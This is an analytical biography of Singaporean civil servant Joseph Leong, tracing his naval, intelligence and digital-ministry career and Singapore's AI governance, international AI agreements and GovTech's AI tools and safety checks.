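# Joseph Leong: career in Singapore's public service and work on digital and AI policy

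## Education, military career and first civilian posts, 1990 to 2022

Joseph Leong Weng Keong is a Singaporean civil servant and former rear-admiral. Since 1 April 2026 he has been Permanent Secretary (Defence), the senior official of Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF). For four years before that he ran the digital ministry, which handles much of the government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Public Service Division (PSD), which announces senior civil service appointments, reported his latest move in *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026) and gave his age as 55. Earlier, he worked in the navy, military intelligence and Singapore's external intelligence agency. Most of the public evidence for those years comes from appointment notices and short items in *Pioneer*, the armed forces' magazine. These are reliable on titles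 and dates but contain very little about what Leong decided in any post.

### Ministers, permanent secretaries and the Administrative Service

A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a Singapore ministry, who runs it and advises the minister, a politician who sits in Parliament and answers there for the ministry's work. MINDEF's list of senior leaders shows the Minister for Defence, Chan Chun Sing, and two junior ministers as political office holders, and Leong first in a separate group of ministry officials. An official's influence is hard to trace because ministers announce policies and take the credit or blame for them, while the advice behind a policy normally stays inside the ministry.

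The bracket after a permanent secretary's title shows the portfolio, and a ministry can have more than one permanent secretary. Defence has two, Leong and Melvyn Ong, who is Permanent Secretary (Defence Development). A Second Permanent Secretary ranks below the ministry's first and often holds similar posts in other ministries. In *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2014), PSD described the second permanent secretary's job as working with the permanent secretary to support the ministry's priorities and "drive major initiatives being undertaken".

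Most permanent secretaries come from the Administrative Service, a corps of generalist officers who move between ministries every few years. Military officers can belong to it while still in uniform. Leong entered it in 1995, in his mid-twenties, and stayed in the armed forces for almost two more decades. Ng Chee Khern, an air force general whose career path Leong later followed closely, entered in the same year and also remained in the forces, according to PSD's *MG(NS) Ng Chee Khern to be Permanent Secretary (Defence Development)* (2014). When a chief of navy stepped down in 2011 after the customary three years, a commentary from RSIS (2011), a Singapore school of international studies, described the admiral as returning to the Administrative Service. Officers like these had a realistic prospect of a second career in the ministries from early on.

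Senior civil servants also run or chair statutory boards, which are public agencies set up by their own laws, each with a board and chief executive, and overseen by a ministry. Yong Ying-I, Leong's predecessor at the digital ministry, did both, according to PSD's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022). From 1999 to 2001, Yong was chief executive of the Infocomm Development Authority, then a new statutory board, while also serving as a deputy secretary in the communications ministry. Yong later chaired the authority's board for a decade.

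### Scholarship and degrees

Leong won the President's cum SAF (Overseas) Scholarship in 1990. It combines the President's Scholarship, the state's most prestigious scholarship for school-leavers, with the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) overseas scholarship, which pays for future officers to study abroad in return for years of service. PSD's *Permanent Secretary Appointment* (2019) also puts his entry into the SAF in 1990, but *Pioneer*'s *Navy Has New Fleet Commander* (2011) dates his enlistment to December 1989. Singapore conscripts young men, so he may have begun national service then and signed on as a regular with the scholarship a few months later.

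Leong holds a Bachelor of Arts in engineering and a Master of Arts from the University of Cambridge, and a Master of Business Administration from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The source is a June 2019 notice from ST Engineering (2019), the defence and engineering group whose board he was then joining. The two Cambridge degrees most likely represent a single course of study, because Cambridge grants its MA to its BA graduates some years later without further examination.

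### From corvettes to military intelligence

Leong's first commands were in the navy, where he led 188 Squadron, which operates the Victory-class missile corvettes, and the First Flotilla, a larger formation of warships. From March to May 2006 he led a Singaporean task group in the northern Arabian Gulf, part of the international effort to rebuild Iraq, as *Pioneer* reported in an earlier item also titled *Navy Has New Fleet Commander* (2009). Between commands he headed the operations planning branch of the Naval Operations Department and directed an office in the Future Systems Directorate.

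He also headed the SAF's Joint Plans and Transformation Department, a post that took him from purely naval work into planning across the army, navy and air force. *Pioneer* listed it among his past appointments in December 2009, so he held it before that month, but no public release gives more precise dates.

Leong was already a rear-admiral when he became Fleet Commander on 4 December 2009, responsible for the readiness of the navy's ships and crews. He handed the post to Lai Chung Han on 7 April 2011. Lai later led the navy and, like Leong, moved to the civil service, where he is now Permanent Secretary (Finance).

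Leong's next two posts were more relevant to his later digital work. One was Chief of Command, Control, Communications, Computers and Intelligence (C4I), a field that covers the networks and analysts that carry information from sensors to commanders. He held the post by 2 April 2012, when the SAF inaugurated a C4I "community" under him. Until then, each service had kept its own communications and intelligence specialists. The new body brought together image analysts, drone operators, communications operators and naval intelligence analysts, as *Pioneer* reported in *SAF Forms C4I Community to Sharpen Information Edge* (2012). Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, said the services had to draw on one another's capabilities and shorten the "sense-to-strike cycle", the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

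MINDEF's *Inauguration of the SAF C4I Community* (2012) gave the community primary responsibility for developing its specialists' skills and knowledge. Leong likewise told *Pioneer* that the immediate priority was to "take care of the people and work on human capital development". He led the people who ran the SAF's networks when the SAF first treated these specialists as one profession, but this evidence does not show that he designed the networks.

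The other post was Director of Military Intelligence, responsible for providing intelligence to the armed forces themselves. By June 2013 Leong held both this post and the C4I post. He was promoted to two-star rear-admiral on 1 July that year, and at the promotion ceremony he shared the credit with "people who work silently behind the scenes in military intelligence and C4I" (Ong Hong Tat, *Greater Responsibility & Recognition*, 2013). Brigadier-General Mervyn Tan took over both posts in February 2014, according to *New Director Military Intelligence/Chief C4I Appointed* (*Pioneer*, 2016). The public releases do not give the date on which Leong took up either post.

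### The Security and Intelligence Division

Leong then became director of the Security and Intelligence Division (SID), which collects and assesses foreign intelligence for Singapore's government. SID belongs to the defence ministry, but its work extends well beyond military matters to terrorism, cyber security, other transnational threats and geopolitics, according to SID's *Our mission*. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the division began in 1966 as a small team doing geopolitical analysis and took its present name a year later. Its work now consists of analysis, operations, technology, international partnerships and corporate services.

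Leong probably succeeded Ng Chee Khern directly as head of the division, at or near the start of May 2014, though no public notice gives the date. Ng was director from September 2010 to April 2014, according to PSD's *Permanent Secretary Appointment (20 March 2017)* (2017), and moved to another post on 1 May. Leong had given up his military intelligence and C4I posts in February 2014. PSD also says his military career lasted 24 years, which would put its end in 2014, since it began in 1990. He was still director in January 2019, when PSD announced that he would leave.

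Almost all of his work there is secret. MINDEF has made public only one operation from those years. In 2016, the division supplied intelligence that helped disrupt a terrorist group's plan to fire rockets at Marina Bay Sands, a hotel and casino complex on Singapore's waterfront. MINDEF credits the division but does not mention Leong. MINDEF's *Security and Intelligence Division Marks 60 Years of Safeguarding Singapore's Security* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as telling a closed-door anniversary event in September 2026 that many of the division's contributions "may never enter the public record".

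Leong was one of four successive directors who left the division to become permanent secretaries or second permanent secretaries. PSD's notices give the details, with *Permanent Secretary Appointments in the Public Sector* (2024) covering the most recent of the four directors.

| Director | Earlier career | Year of move | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chee Wee Kiong | Brigadier-general | 2010 | Second Permanent Secretary (Foreign Affairs) |
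| Ng Chee Khern | Major-general, former Chief of Air Force | 2014 | Permanent Secretary (Defence Development) |
| Joseph Leong | Rear-admiral, former Director of Military Intelligence | 2019 | Permanent Secretary (Defence Development) |
| Lau Peet Meng | Deputy commissioner of police | 2024 | Permanent Secretary (Transport Development) |

Four in a row is unlikely to be chance. Over these years the government evidently filled the directorship with people it thought capable of running a ministry. It is unclear whether the directorship itself helped their careers. All four were already senior when appointed, and the government may have chosen them for their later posts for the same reasons it made them directors.

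Directing the division is not the usual route to the top of a ministry. Of the eleven permanent secretaries and second permanent secretaries whose posts changed in PSD's February 2022 notice, only Leong and Ng had done so. There is also little evidence of specialisation, since the four directors went to three different ministries. Ng and Leong both later took charge of Smart Nation, Singapore's national programme for using digital technology, but two cases are too few to establish a path from intelligence to digital policy.

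### Three posts in 2019

On 1 March 2019 Leong became Permanent Secretary (Defence Development). When Ng took the same post in 2014, PSD said it oversaw manpower, finance, information technology, and the acquisition and research of defence technology. Another official was the ministry's Permanent Secretary (Defence), a post Leong did not take up until 2026.

He also joined the Ministry of Communications and Information, which later became the digital ministry, as second permanent secretary. He was "designate" in March 2019 and took the full title on 1 April. This was his first post in the ministry, which he later led.

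Leong also held a third post, Second Permanent Secretary (Cybersecurity) in the Prime Minister's Office. PSD's notice of 28 January 2019 does not include it among the appointments, but ST Engineering listed it among his current posts on 6 June, so it began between those dates. PSD's later career summaries give only the year, 2019.

Yong Ying-I was the senior official in both the communications and cybersecurity portfolios until retiring on 1 April 2022. In its tribute to Yong, PSD credits the ministry in that period with work on digital infrastructure, regulation and diplomacy, and does not mention AI. As Yong's deputy, Leong presumably contributed to some of this work, but PSD does not say which part, and its summary of his career gives only his titles.

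### The ST Engineering board

Leong became a director of ST Engineering on 7 June 2019. The company, which is listed on the Singapore Exchange, works in aerospace, electronics, land systems and ships, and had about 22,000 employees at the time. He was a non-executive, "non-independent" director, with no part in daily management. ST Engineering's *Annual Report 2022* describes two other directors, the Chief of Defence Force and the Chief Defence Scientist, as non-independent because of their positions in the defence ministry. The same reasoning fits Leong, whose post covered buying defence technology.

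The seat on ST Engineering's board seems to have been tied to the post of Permanent Secretary (Defence Development). Neo Kian Hong, an earlier holder of the post, resigned from the board in August 2018 after leaving that job, according to Aviation News Online's *ST Engineering non-executive director Neo Kian Hong steps down*. Leong resigned from the board in April 2022, the month he left the defence post to become Permanent Secretary (Communications and Information).

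Leong was on ST Engineering's board in 2021, when the company set new five-year targets. One was to triple annual revenue from cloud services, AI analytics and cybersecurity to more than S$500 million by 2026. The company attributes its strategy to the board and management together, and its annual report does not give Leong's views on the AI business.

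## Permanent Secretary for digital affairs, 2022 to 2026

On 1 April 2022 Leong took three posts that made him the senior official for almost all of the Singapore government's digital work. As Permanent Secretary (Communications and Information) he ran the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI), which became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in 2024. His other two posts, Permanent Secretary (Cybersecurity) and Permanent Secretary (Smart Nation and Digital Government Group), were in the Prime Minister's Office.

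### Why one official held three posts

According to the Public Service Division's notice of February 2022, Leong took over communications and cybersecurity from Yong Ying-I, whose deputy he had been. He took over Smart Nation, the only area new to him, from Ng Chee Khern, who moved to the manpower ministry.

The division went back to May 2017, when the government set up the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Formation of The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group*, the group drew staff from the finance ministry, MCI and an existing Smart Nation office. It also took over GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital systems, from MCI. From then on, one permanent secretary dealt with the government's own use of technology and another with the digital economy and digital society.

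The official reason for putting Leong in charge of both was coordination. According to MDDI's *New Board Chairman Appointed to GovTech* (2022), his combined posts would bring "greater synergies" to work on government, the economy and society, and would strengthen digital infrastructure and cybersecurity. The announcement, which also made him chairman of GovTech, does not describe any problem with the earlier arrangement, so it offers only a thin explanation for the change. But the government also gave Chng Kai Fong, a former head of Singapore's investment promotion agency, the second-ranking post in each of the three portfolios, which suggests it wanted to link the portfolios themselves and not simply fit a job around Leong.

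### The 2023 merger and the 2024 renaming

On 12 September 2023 the government told staff that the Smart Nation group would merge with MCI's digital development functions from October. Leong had by then led both sides for eighteen months. The enlarged group would remain part of the Prime Minister's Office, but MCI would administer it, according to MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (2023). The merger undid much of the 2017 separation.

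MCI was renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) on 8 July 2024, nine months after the merger. The Prime Minister's Office said the name reflected the ministry's role in driving the national digital agenda, according to Marketing-Interactive's *MCI to be renamed Ministry of Digital Development and Information*. The ministry kept its responsibilities for information policy, media development and public communications. In a written answer to Parliament that August, MDDI (2024) also attributed the change to a growing digital development agenda.

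On the same day, Leong became Permanent Secretary (Digital Development and Information) and Permanent Secretary (Smart Nation), and remained Permanent Secretary (Cybersecurity). The Public Service Division described the changes as re-designations, meaning new titles for posts he already held.

### The minister, Chng and the deputy secretaries

Josephine Teo had been the minister for more than ten months when Leong arrived, according to the dates in the Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*. She leads the government's work on digital development, public communications, Smart Nation strategy and cybersecurity, according to her biography in Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour*. Leong's three posts therefore closely matched her responsibilities. She set out policy in Parliament and signed agreements with foreign ministers, while he ran the ministry.

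Chng's role is harder to determine because his titles kept changing. He began as second permanent secretary in all three portfolios. In 2023 he was promoted to Permanent Secretary (Development) in each, though Leong remained the ministry's senior official. By mid-2024 Chng had given up the Smart Nation role and was Permanent Secretary (Information and Development), which suggests that he oversaw public information and the ministry's own development. Augustin Lee was by then the second permanent secretary for Smart Nation, and from July 2024 he also held a similar post in the education ministry. In 2025 Chng's title changed again, to cover development in all three portfolios. The appointment notices give titles but not duties, so they do not show which decisions were Chng's and which were Leong's.

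Below them, MDDI's *Senior Management* lists three deputy secretaries from the period after the renaming:

- Poon Hong Yuen, for the digital economy and international work
- Sim Feng-Ji, for digital government
- Gwenda Fong, for digital society and development

An earlier list, MCI's *Senior Management*, includes Poon and Fong but no digital government post, so the post's later addition reflects the merger. Both lists also include David Koh, chief executive of the Cyber Security Agency.

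More is public about Fong's duties than about the other deputies'. When she became a deputy secretary in January 2023, her work covered digital infrastructure, regulation of the digital sector, strategic planning and corporate development, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Moderator*. None of the three deputies had AI in their title. They probably shared responsibility for it, and Poon was the most likely to handle agreements with other governments.

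### The national AI strategy

Singapore launched its National AI Strategy 2.0 in December 2023, at the first Singapore Conference on AI. Research is one of the strategy's three "activity drivers", areas of activity meant to produce excellence in AI. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) said that participants at the 2023 conference drew up twelve questions about the future of AI, many of them on governance and safety, and that the government used these in setting its research priorities.

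The strategy also needed people and investment. In March 2024 Teo announced plans to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 (*Speech by Minister for Communications and Information, Josephine Teo*, 2024). Three months later the Singaporean and US governments reported that American companies were setting up AI centres in Singapore in line with the strategy. These companies' existing and committed AI investments, made with local partners, totalled more than S$50 billion, and companies from both countries had promised to help train over 130,000 workers (MDDI, *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The two governments' figures include much planned spending and training, so they are better evidence of companies' interest in Singapore than of what the strategy achieved.

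### AI Verify and the governance frameworks

AI Verify is Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board under the digital ministry, developed it to support the safe, secure and trustworthy development, deployment and evaluation of AI. Its closest American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2023 the two agencies had finished matching the provisions of the two frameworks, so that a company following one can see how much of the other it already meets.

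A separate set of documents offers guidance on governing AI, and the ministry has extended it as the technology changed:

| Year | Framework | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Model AI Governance Framework | General principles for AI |
| 2024 | Update for generative AI | AI that produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions |
| 2026 | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction |

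The government launched the agentic framework in January 2026, a little over two months before Leong left. A report on *ministry of digital development and information*, the trade site MARKETECH APAC's page of news about the ministry, calls it the first comprehensive framework of its kind in the world. Teo had described the underlying problem in April 2025: AI systems could plan, delegate and carry out complex tasks, and they were spreading quickly because running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost over 99% less than in late 2022.

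Guidance of this sort is of limited use unless someone can check whether a system meets it, and Teo conceded that the science of AI safety was still at an early stage. To build up testing, the government worked in 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a group that organises AI evaluations, on an exercise in which people from different cultures and language groups in the Asia-Pacific tried to provoke unsafe behaviour from AI models. In early 2025 the government began a pilot to match companies that needed their generative AI applications tested with firms that could test them.

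Teo's speeches and the joint fact sheet with the United States credit this work to the government, the ministry or IMDA, and do not name Leong. The 2019 framework dates from before he ran the ministry. He was the senior official when the later policies came out, and they presumably passed through his office, but that does not show that he wrote them.

### International agreements and dialogues

The record of the ministry's foreign work is fuller, showing who led each meeting or signed each agreement. Leong appears in three of the nine cases below.

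| Date | Meeting or agreement | Who chaired, signed or led | Is Leong named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Visit by China's cyber coordinator | Wang Lei called on Leong | Yes |
| November 2022 | Third Singapore-Shenzhen smart city meeting | Leong and Qin Weizhong, mayor of Shenzhen | Yes |
| October 2023 | First US dialogue on critical and emerging technology | Vivian Balakrishnan and Josephine Teo for Singapore; Jake Sullivan and Seth Center for the US | No |
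| December 2023 | Fourth Singapore-Shenzhen smart city meeting | Leong and Qin | Yes |
| June 2024 | US-Singapore roundtable on AI | Teo and Gina Raimondo, US commerce secretary | No |
| June 2024 | First China digital policy dialogue | Tan Kiat How, a junior minister, and Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration | No |
| July 2024 | Second US dialogue | Balakrishnan and Teo; Sullivan and Antony Blinken | No |
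| November 2024 | UK memorandum on AI safety | Teo and Peter Kyle, UK technology secretary | No |
| April 2025 | Conference behind the Singapore Consensus | Teo gave the opening remarks; eight experts planned the programme | No |

Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, paid Leong a courtesy call on 18 October 2022, during a cybersecurity conference in Singapore. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they discussed cooperation in the "cyber and digital realm" and agreed that such cooperation was essential given geopolitical tension and a weak world economy. The ministry's short note does not mention AI.

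Leong's work with Shenzhen was more substantial. Singapore and Shenzhen launched the Singapore-China (Shenzhen) Smart City Initiative in 2019 to build digital and business links, and a joint committee oversees it. Yong led the first committee meeting for Singapore, according to MDDI's *Singapore strengthens digital collaboration with Shenzhen to create new market opportunities* (2020), so Leong took over that role when he became Permanent Secretary.

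Leong co-chaired the third Singapore-China Smart City Initiative meeting on 25 November 2022. According to MDDI's *8 MOUs signed at the 3rd Singapore China Smart City Initiative* (2022), the committee launched 14 projects, twice as many as the year before, and organisations from both sides signed eight memorandums of understanding. His speech that day, *Speech by PS Joseph Leong* (Leong, 2022), is one of the few long statements under his own name from these years. Most of it was about trade, start-ups and exchanges of students and workers. His prime example of cooperation was an agreement to address the lack of legal recognition for electronic bills of lading, the documents that control who may collect shipped goods. He hoped the initiative would become "an effective pathfinder for digital and smart city co-operation" for Southeast Asia and southern China, and he asked officials to look for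 compatible rules to make cross-border business easier.

Leong mentioned AI once in the speech, in an example. Strides Digital, a Singaporean company, and DST, an electric vehicle company from Shenzhen, planned to build an AI model to keep vehicle batteries in good condition. He presented this as a business project and did not discuss the risks of AI or how to govern it.

AI was more prominent at the next meeting, in Shenzhen in December 2023. One of the 14 new projects used AI for e-commerce logistics, and the new memorandums covered AI, innovation and talent exchanges. MDDI's *Singapore and Shenzhen Drive Smart City Collaboration with 14 New Projects* (2023) quotes Leong on the two cities' shared interest in "harnessing digital technologies for the common good", but again includes no specific comment from him on AI. Leong deserves credit for co-chairing the committee, though the projects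 belonged to the companies, universities and agencies that signed up to them.

**The United States.** The first US-Singapore dialogue on critical and emerging technology took place in Washington on 12 October 2023 and covered six fields, including AI, biotechnology and defence innovation. The two governments mostly stated what they intended to do. On AI, they planned a joint AI Governance Group to develop shared principles and exchange information. They also hoped to expand AI safety research between the US National Science Foundation and AI Singapore, a national research programme (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *U.S.-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue*, 2023).

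In June 2024, Singapore and the United States announced plans for their AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI, to work together. Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. At the second dialogue, on 31 July, the governments arranged for the institutes' scientists to meet that September and choose projects on testing and safer model development. NIST and IMDA planned to extend their mapping to generative AI and explore whether they could align their benchmarks and their guidelines for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2024), also announced plans for a third dialogue in the United States in 2025.

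**Digital policy dialogue with China.** Singapore held a separate dialogue with China in Beijing on 27 June 2024. It grew out of an agreement the two countries' leaders reached in April 2023 (Tan, 2024, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*). The more concrete result was an agreement to promote common baseline standards for moving commercial data across borders. On AI, the two sides agreed to encourage companies and research institutions to learn from one another and to improve their understanding of each other's governance frameworks (MDDI, 2024, *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue*). The dialogue did not include joint testing work of the kind Singapore was planning with the United States.

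Singapore's memorandum with the United Kingdom in November 2024 dealt specifically with AI safety, whereas two earlier agreements covered the use of data and technology in government. Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* lists four areas of work: research on safer systems, international norms and standards, exchanges between the two countries' safety institutes, and frameworks for testing AI throughout its life cycle. Teo said the reason for acting with willing partners was that "global discussions take a lot longer".

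The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities in AI safety. It came out of the second Singapore Conference on AI, on 26 April 2025. Teo asked the researchers, companies and officials there to produce a roadmap for global research on AI safety and to find ways to turn that research into policy. She thanked by name the eight members of the expert planning committee, none of whom was a civil servant. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned about the technology's risks, and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin from China.

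### Why permanent secretaries rarely appear in the record

In all three of his appearances, Leong's counterpart was a foreign ministry official or a city's mayor. When another country sent a cabinet minister, Singapore's ministers chaired or signed, which is ordinary protocol where ministers are responsible for policy.

In November 2023, six Singaporean permanent secretaries or their deputies visited Hong Kong to meet their counterparts for talks on subjects that included communications and information technology. Leong would have been an obvious person to send, but the Hong Kong government's announcement, *7th Singapore-Hong Kong Permanent Secretaries Exchange Programme concludes successfully*, does not name any of the visitors, so it is unclear from the announcement whether he went.

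Leong's absence from the AI agreements is therefore weak evidence about his influence either way. A permanent secretary would normally oversee the preparation for a minister's dialogue with the United States or China. Only internal papers might show how much Leong shaped the terms and how much he left to Chng, Poon or IMDA.

### The handover to Chng Kai Fong

Leong left all three posts on 1 April 2026, exactly four years after taking them, and became Permanent Secretary (Defence). Chng, who had worked under him throughout, succeeded him in all three, according to the Public Service Division. The government thus kept the combination of posts it had created in 2022.

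Foo Chi Hsia, a diplomat who had also worked on international affairs at IMDA, became second permanent secretary for digital development and for Smart Nation on the same day. By November 2026 the ministry had another second permanent secretary, Wong Kang Jet, for information and cybersecurity. MDDI's list of senior staff for that month includes a Government Chief AI Officer, He Ruimin, and a Deputy Secretary (Development & Artificial Intelligence), Pao Jia Yu. The list gives no starting dates, so either of these AI posts could have begun while Leong was still in charge.

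## Chairman of GovTech: AI inside the government

Leong became chairman of the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) on the day he took over the digital ministry. The ministry's policies dealt with AI in the country as a whole, while GovTech supplied AI tools to civil servants. GovTech's chairman signs a message at the front of each annual report. Leong signed four of these messages, which are the most regular statements on technology under his own name.

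### What GovTech does and who runs it

GovTech was established in 2016. Its mandate is to develop technology for the rest of the government and to strengthen the government's own engineering skills, according to a GovTech factsheet. Its best-known product is Singpass, the digital identity that residents use for public services. Much of its other work is invisible to the public. For example, it spent more than two years helping 41 agencies move 213 systems from an ageing government cloud to newer ones, according to GovTech's *Annual Report 2024/2025*.

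The chief executive runs the agency from day to day, and the chairman leads the board that oversees it. GovTech's *Our team* shows that, as of October 2026, chief executive Goh Wei Boon heads an executive committee of eleven and sits on the board. The chairman sits only on the board, where eight of the twelve members come from outside government. Leong worked with at least two chief executives. Kok Ping Soon signed the accounts with him in July 2022, as GovTech's *Financial Statements FY 2021 2022* (2022) shows, and Goh did so three years later.

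Leong had more influence over GovTech than a chairman normally would, because he was also the senior official of the Smart Nation group, which included GovTech. His predecessor as chairman, Ng Chee Khern, had held the same two roles. MDDI expected better coordination because Leong also held the communications and cybersecurity posts. A decision about whether officers may use a commercial AI model, for instance, falls under all three portfolios because GovTech has to build the service, someone has to judge the security risk, and the government becomes a customer of the industry it regulates. Leong could settle such questions without negotiating with another permanent secretary, though no public document describes him doing so.

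When he took the post, he already chaired DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation, and had served on the board of the Defence Science and Technology Agency.

### When Leong left the chair

Leong was still chairman on 14 July 2025, when he and Goh signed the accounts published by GovTech (2025). Chng Kai Fong had taken over by 16 July 2026, when he answered staff questions about redundancies, according to *GovTech addresses staff questions, concerns in “Ask Me Anything” session* (Lim, 2026).

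Chng probably succeeded Leong as GovTech chairman on 1 April 2026, when he took over Leong's three posts as permanent secretary. But EDB's *Board changes at the Singapore Economic Development Board*, which lists Chng's posts from that day, does not mention the GovTech chair. The handover may have been earlier, because in October 2026 GovTech's list of directors still gave Chng's title as Permanent Secretary (Information and Development), a post he had held in 2024. He may have joined the board under that title, as chairman or as an ordinary member, and GovTech may never have updated it.

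GovTech published its 2025/26 annual report on 16 October 2026, according to GovTech's *Media*. The report covers Leong's last months as chairman, but his successor, Chng, probably signed the chairman's message. Whoever is chairman at publication seems to sign it, since Leong signed the 2021/22 message even though that financial year ended the day before he became chairman.

### From cloud computing to AI in four messages

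Leong's first message, in GovTech's *Annual Report 2021/2022*, covers the pandemic, moving government systems to the cloud and redesigning services around citizens' needs, but does not mention AI.

A year later, GovTech's 2022/23 report gave AI its own heading. Leong wrote that the "AI revolution is already changing the way we work" and that the government would have to move fast to deepen its capabilities. He named two early products, a chatbot for officers called Pair and an AI search engine for a public jobs website. He also warned of cyberattacks, saying that new technologies would bring new threats and that GovTech had to build secure platforms to keep the trust of citizens and businesses.

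Leong's 2023/24 message, in GovTech's *Annual Report 2023*, mostly lists what GovTech had built. Pair had gained a search function. AIBots let agencies make their own chatbots, and LaunchPad gave officers one place to try out AI models and prototypes. A year-long call on LaunchPad drew more than 400 ideas. Leong also widened his account of risk from attackers outside the government to include faults in its own AI systems. He reported that GovTech was improving its ability to test AI and had written playbooks on AI safety and security for developers.

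In 2024/25 Leong wrote that the government was "still in the early stages" of using AI for public good. This was more cautious than his talk of a revolution two years before, but both can be true, since AI can change office work quickly while public services change slowly. He also gave figures for the time AI tools saved, which the earlier messages had not done. He tied AI to trust more directly, writing that advances in AI made GovTech's work on a trusted digital government "more critical than ever".

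GovTech had reason to worry about trust. In its 2021 survey, citizens wanted better security in government digital services, and in the 2023 survey they were least satisfied with security, though 83 per cent were very or extremely satisfied overall. The annual reports include both surveys, but Leong did not mention either result in his messages.

### Pair, AIBots and Transcribe

Pair is a general assistant for public officers. An officer types a request, and a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, drafts an email, summarises research or writes code for the officer to edit. Leong described the first version as based on ChatGPT, which suggests that GovTech built it around an existing commercial model.

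By late 2024 Pair had 55,000 users across 148 agencies, half of them active, according to GovInsider's *Government’s role important to ensure use of AI for public good*. Singapore has about 150,000 public officers (The Star, *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*, 2026), so roughly one in five or six was using Pair actively. That is a respectable share for a voluntary tool less than two years old, but well short of general use. Leong said in his 2024/25 message that Pair saved an average of 50 minutes per task in coding, writing and data analysis, but he did not explain who made the estimate. Many office tasks take less than 50 minutes, so the average must come from longer jobs.

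AIBots is for narrower jobs, and lets officers with no coding skills set up a chatbot for a particular purpose and share it with colleagues. Such chatbots usually combine written instructions with a set of documents. When someone asks a question, the software finds the relevant passages and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. For example, a human resources team could load its leave rules and let staff ask the chatbot about them. The answers would depend on the quality of the documents, so an out-of-date rule would produce a wrong answer that sounded certain.

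The Transcribe software records meetings and turns speech into text. GovTech also used it in the call centres of ServiceSG, which handles enquiries for many agencies. It transcribes each call and AI drafts a summary, so the agent no longer has to write up the case from memory. By March 2025 the call-centre system supported 26 hotlines.

### The 72 per cent saving

Leong reported that Transcribe had cut the time agents spend documenting a case by 72 per cent, or about 99 seconds a call. By those figures, the time fell from roughly 138 seconds to about 38.

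Chang Sau Sheong, GovTech's chief technology officer, told GovInsider that AI had enabled agents on the social ministry's hotlines to handle 40 per cent more calls. Saving 99 seconds per call would produce that increase if an average call, including the paperwork, had previously taken a little under six minutes. That is a believable length for a call about financial help, so the two claims are consistent, though both come from GovTech.

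The bigger uncertainty is what the 72 per cent measures. Leong attributed it to transcription in his message, but elsewhere in the same report GovTech attributes it to both transcription and call summaries. GovTech also calls the time saved "after-call work", which may cover more than documentation. It does not say how many calls it timed or whether it compared the same agents before and after. It also gives no error rate, which matters because callers in Singapore often switch between languages in one sentence.

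Agents also need time to check the summaries. If correcting each one takes 30 seconds and GovTech left this out of its measurement, the real saving would be 69 seconds, or 50 per cent. That would still be useful, but agents under pressure to take more calls might skip the check, and the next officer to open the file would then rely on any mistake in the summary.

### Litmus, Sentinel and the safety checks

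In the same message, Leong named two safety tools, Litmus and Sentinel, which he said would guide developers in building safe and reliable AI applications. GovTech's report describes them only as making "safety and reliability features" easy for developers to use, without specifying what each tool checks or when it runs. The report also says that GovTech developed safety tests and guardrails for government chatbots. The names suggest that Litmus does the testing and Sentinel provides the guardrails.

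Developers normally test a chatbot's safety before release by sending it many prompts meant to provoke bad answers, such as abuse, dangerous advice or the disclosure of personal data. They score the replies, fix what they can and repeat the test after each change. GovTech wrote some of its tests specifically for Singapore.

A guardrail is a separate filter that runs while people use the application. It can check a user's message before the model receives it, and the model's reply before the user sees it. If it detects something harmful, it blocks or replaces the text. GovTech's clearest example is LionGuard, a guardrail for Singlish, the local form of English that mixes in words from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. Filters built for standard English can easily miss insults in Singlish.

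Neither method catches everything. Testers cannot anticipate every prompt, and a filter that looks for abuse would pass a polite but wrong answer about who qualifies for a grant. GovTech's written guidance addresses some of these gaps. Its Responsible AI Playbook explains how to assess and monitor AI products, and its Cybersecurity Playbook sets out safeguards for buying, building and running LLM applications. GovTech's own attack team tested the security measures. Enterprise Singapore, the agency for business development and standards, approved the security playbook as the basis for a national technical reference, so the playbook may also affect private companies.

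### How much the messages reveal about Leong

Annual reports are partly meant to show an agency's achievements, and staff usually help write the chairman's message. Leong's messages show signs of both. His first two contain almost the same sentence about GovTech's progress since announcing its "cloud-first" strategy in 2018, and his last two contain almost the same promise to minimise GovTech's digital footprint. None of the messages describes a failed AI project or a tool that officers disliked.

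In May 2026 Jasmin Lau, the junior minister in charge of GovTech, told its staff that Pair and AIBots were freeing officers from laborious tasks, but also expressed worry about officers who used AI because their bosses wanted it. Lau (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall* that AI could become a "reflex action" and that people might stop questioning its output. Leong may have had similar worries, but he did not express them in the annual reports.

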